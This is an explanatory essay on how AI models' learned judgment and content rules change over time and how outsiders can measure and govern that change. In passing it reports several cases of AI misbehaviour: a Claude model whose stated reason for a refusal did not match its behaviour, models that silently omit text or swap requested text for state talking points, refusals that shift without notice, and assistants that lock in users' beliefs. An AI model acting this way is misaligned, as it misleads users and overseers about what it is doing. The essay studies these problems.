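Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic's constitution for Claude will probably change in important ways, and that parts of their thinking may look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". They intend to revise it as their understanding improves. But the passage, quoted in the critical essay *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, doesn't specify which judgments are most doubtful or when Anthropic will review them.

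One objection is that a model trained to use judgment learns the judgment of its own period. *Reading the Room* (2026) argues that current methods require a fixed target, represented in the training data, while social norms keep changing. It says this applies even to methods designed to represent many groups, because they capture differences among people at one moment but not changes over time. The paper proposes that models follow the norms a community currently shares and enforces. Such a model would stay up to date, but it might also adopt the community's prejudices.

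Learned judgment is also harder to inspect than a written rule. A critic can quote a sentence from Twitter's old policy and argue that it should go. To find a bad assumption in a model's judgment, the critic has to ask the model many questions and look for a pattern in its answers. The model's own explanations may be unreliable. In its test of political flyers, for example, the Oversight Board found that one Claude model's stated reason for refusing didn't match its behaviour.

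A model with good judgment should also change its answer when the reasons count against it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this with a principle from probability theory. If someone updates beliefs rationally, their starting belief can't predict the direction of the change, because they would already have taken anything predictable into account. The researchers recorded how confident a model sounded before and after reasoning, and fitted a line:

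change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

*M* should be zero. If *M* is 0.1, the average change in confidence will be 6 percentage points higher for a model that starts at 80 per cent than for one that starts at 20 per cent. A positive *M* means that a model's reasoning tends to move it further towards its first opinion.

They found this tendency to be widespread among models and system prompts, on forecasting questions, value-laden questions from a Reddit debating forum, and decisions about which research papers to accept. Where the right answer was known, a higher score predicted lower accuracy. The test is limited because another language model judged how confident the answers sounded, and because newer systems have since replaced the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4.

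Models can also be swayed too easily. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested models trained on their own moral arguments. It distinguishes consistency, such as giving the same verdict when the options appear in reverse order, from validity, which includes resisting a user's slanted account of a dispute. It concludes that this training made models decisive but pliable. A company that tested only for consistency could mistake such a model for one with sound judgment.

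### Measuring changes from outside

Dai and colleagues ran tests every two weeks and found unannounced changes in refusals about Israel and abortion. Such tests can check both learned judgment and written rules. Their system, AI Watchman, put the words "repeat after me" before each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages, in English and in Chinese translation, and searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals. The researchers used the same version of each page throughout, so edits to Wikipedia couldn't affect the results.

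In September 2025 GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent. DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. Refusal rates varied widely by subject. DeepSeek refused 30.9 per cent of pages on topics politically sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4 per cent.

The sudden changes involved few articles. GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion jumped because it began refusing two of the roughly ten articles in that category, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Dai and colleagues therefore repeated some requests to GPT-4.1 a hundred times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control article. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had never refused that article in the regular tests. Testing each request only once can therefore miss a restriction as well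 as exaggerate one.

The rates didn't include some refusals. When DeepSeek was asked in April 2025 to repeat text about Taiwan, it instead replied that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or left out passages. The researchers could identify such replies only by reading many of them, and had to rewrite almost the entire list of refusal phrases when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1.

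Running the tests every week for a year would cost an estimated $11,180 to $14,300 in fees to the AI companies. Repeating every question to measure chance variation could multiply that by a hundred. The Oversight Board's test in March 2026 was a single round, so it can't show whether refusals were increasing or declining.

A company could use the same method to check its own reversals. It could ask the product the same questions before and after withdrawing a rule, to see whether the old behaviour persists in the model's weights or a forgotten filter.

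### Training and testing on moral change

Some researchers want models to learn how values change over time. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 for each of nine centuries, using texts written between 1221 and 2022. The resulting 18 models stood in for people of each period, and the researchers measured the models' values with 5,104 questions.

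They then set a second model three tasks: keeping up with the changing values, predicting later ones, and interacting with the historical models while each influenced the other. One method retrained the second model on each new century's preferences. Another projected past trends forward. For example, if support for an answer rose from 40 to 60 per cent between two centuries, a straight-line forecast would put it at 80 per cent in the next.

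*ProgressGym* reports mixed results, which it calls exploratory and far from conclusive. When the researchers trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a more elaborate forecast scored slightly lower than simple retraining at prediction (30.07 against 31.68) but higher when the models influenced each other (38.96 against 36.65). With reinforcement learning, the same forecasting method did better on the first two tasks, but on the third it damaged the model so badly that the model stopped following instructions.

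The historical models are poor substitutes for people of the past. Nearly all the texts were in English, and the researchers built the models from a modern one that had already learned modern views. They acknowledge that the models had limited ability to reflect historical trends. The timescale is also a problem because each step covered a century, while Facebook's ban lasted 107 days.

*ProgressGym* also measures progress by how closely a model's values match those of later centuries. The researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but this score rewards a model for matching whatever came next. A model trained this way could learn to predict changes in opinion without learning to distinguish improvements from other changes.

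Later work looks at whether AI could stop opinions from changing. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a feedback loop. An AI system learns from its users' beliefs and repeats them, and the users treat the answer as independent confirmation. Everyone then counts the same evidence twice. In their mathematical model, one AI system serves *N* − 1 people. The number *a* is how much weight it gives each person's belief, and *b* is how much weight each person gives its answer. The group fails to reach the truth if

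(*N* − 1) × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 people, this happens when both weights are above 0.1. The model leaves out conversations between people and any knowledge the AI system gains independently, such as by checking facts.

The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small OpenAI model and had each repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated people were copies of the same language model, and they received no new evidence from outside the simulation.

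Evidence from real users was weaker. The study examined nearly 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models and found that the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages dropped when new versions arrived. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. People may also change what they ask a chatbot about without changing what they believe.

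Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model personal assistants that learn their users' values and then influence them. If an assistant learns slowly, it pulls its user back towards values the user used to hold. Suppose social conditions change at a steady speed *v*, and people adjust to them at rate *w*. The assistant influences its user with strength *α* and updates its picture of the user at rate *λ*. Leaving out friends and random variation, the paper's equations imply that the user's values will trail behind conditions by

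(*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

If *α* and *λ* are equal, the assistant doubles the delay. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, the delay is eleven times as long as it would be without it. A rule fixed in an AI model's weights resembles an assistant that never updates, and under the paper's equations the gap then keeps growing. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that AI systems should adapt over time. They don't claim that the values best suited to current conditions are morally right. Their equations describe a simplified society in which everyone has an assistant.

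Two studies suggest that people's views may be less easily fixed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that participants gave more priority to personal concerns while using a language model, but the effect had weakened by the next task. Their values and advice did not detectably converge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined submissions to competitions with public leaderboards and found that, after ChatGPT's release, competitors quickly converged on 42 as the arbitrary starting value for their programs' random numbers, but their strategies did not necessarily become more alike. Neither study followed people through years of advice on moral questions, which is how lock-in would presumably develop.

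### Revision under pressure

If a company can easily correct a rule, it can also easily change it for the worse, as the 2025 edits to Grok's instructions show. xAI could undo the edits quickly, but the harmful posts had already appeared. Changing Grok's behavior by retraining would have taken longer and given more people a chance to object.

Policies read at run time carry the same risk. A platform could add a claim to its policy to please an official and delete it when the official left office, and neither edit would leave a trace in the classifier's weights. A public log of every change, with its date, its reason and any outside request, would make this harder to hide. Expiry dates need similar protection, because lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure.

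Anthropic keeps the power to revise Claude's constitution. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that the document makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every amendment, and to announce publicly when it overrules either of them. This would be a weak check, because Askell works for Anthropic and the company trains the model, but outsiders would at least learn of the disagreement.

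A company could also make some rules harder to change than others. It might let one manager revise a ban on a disputed factual claim, but require a long delay and outside review before anyone could loosen the ban on sexual images of children. Someone would still have to decide which rules to protect, and could wrongly include a disputed one. If Facebook had given extra protection to its bans on the claims it considered debunked in February 2021, it would have taken longer to reverse its ban on the claim that COVID-19 was man-made.
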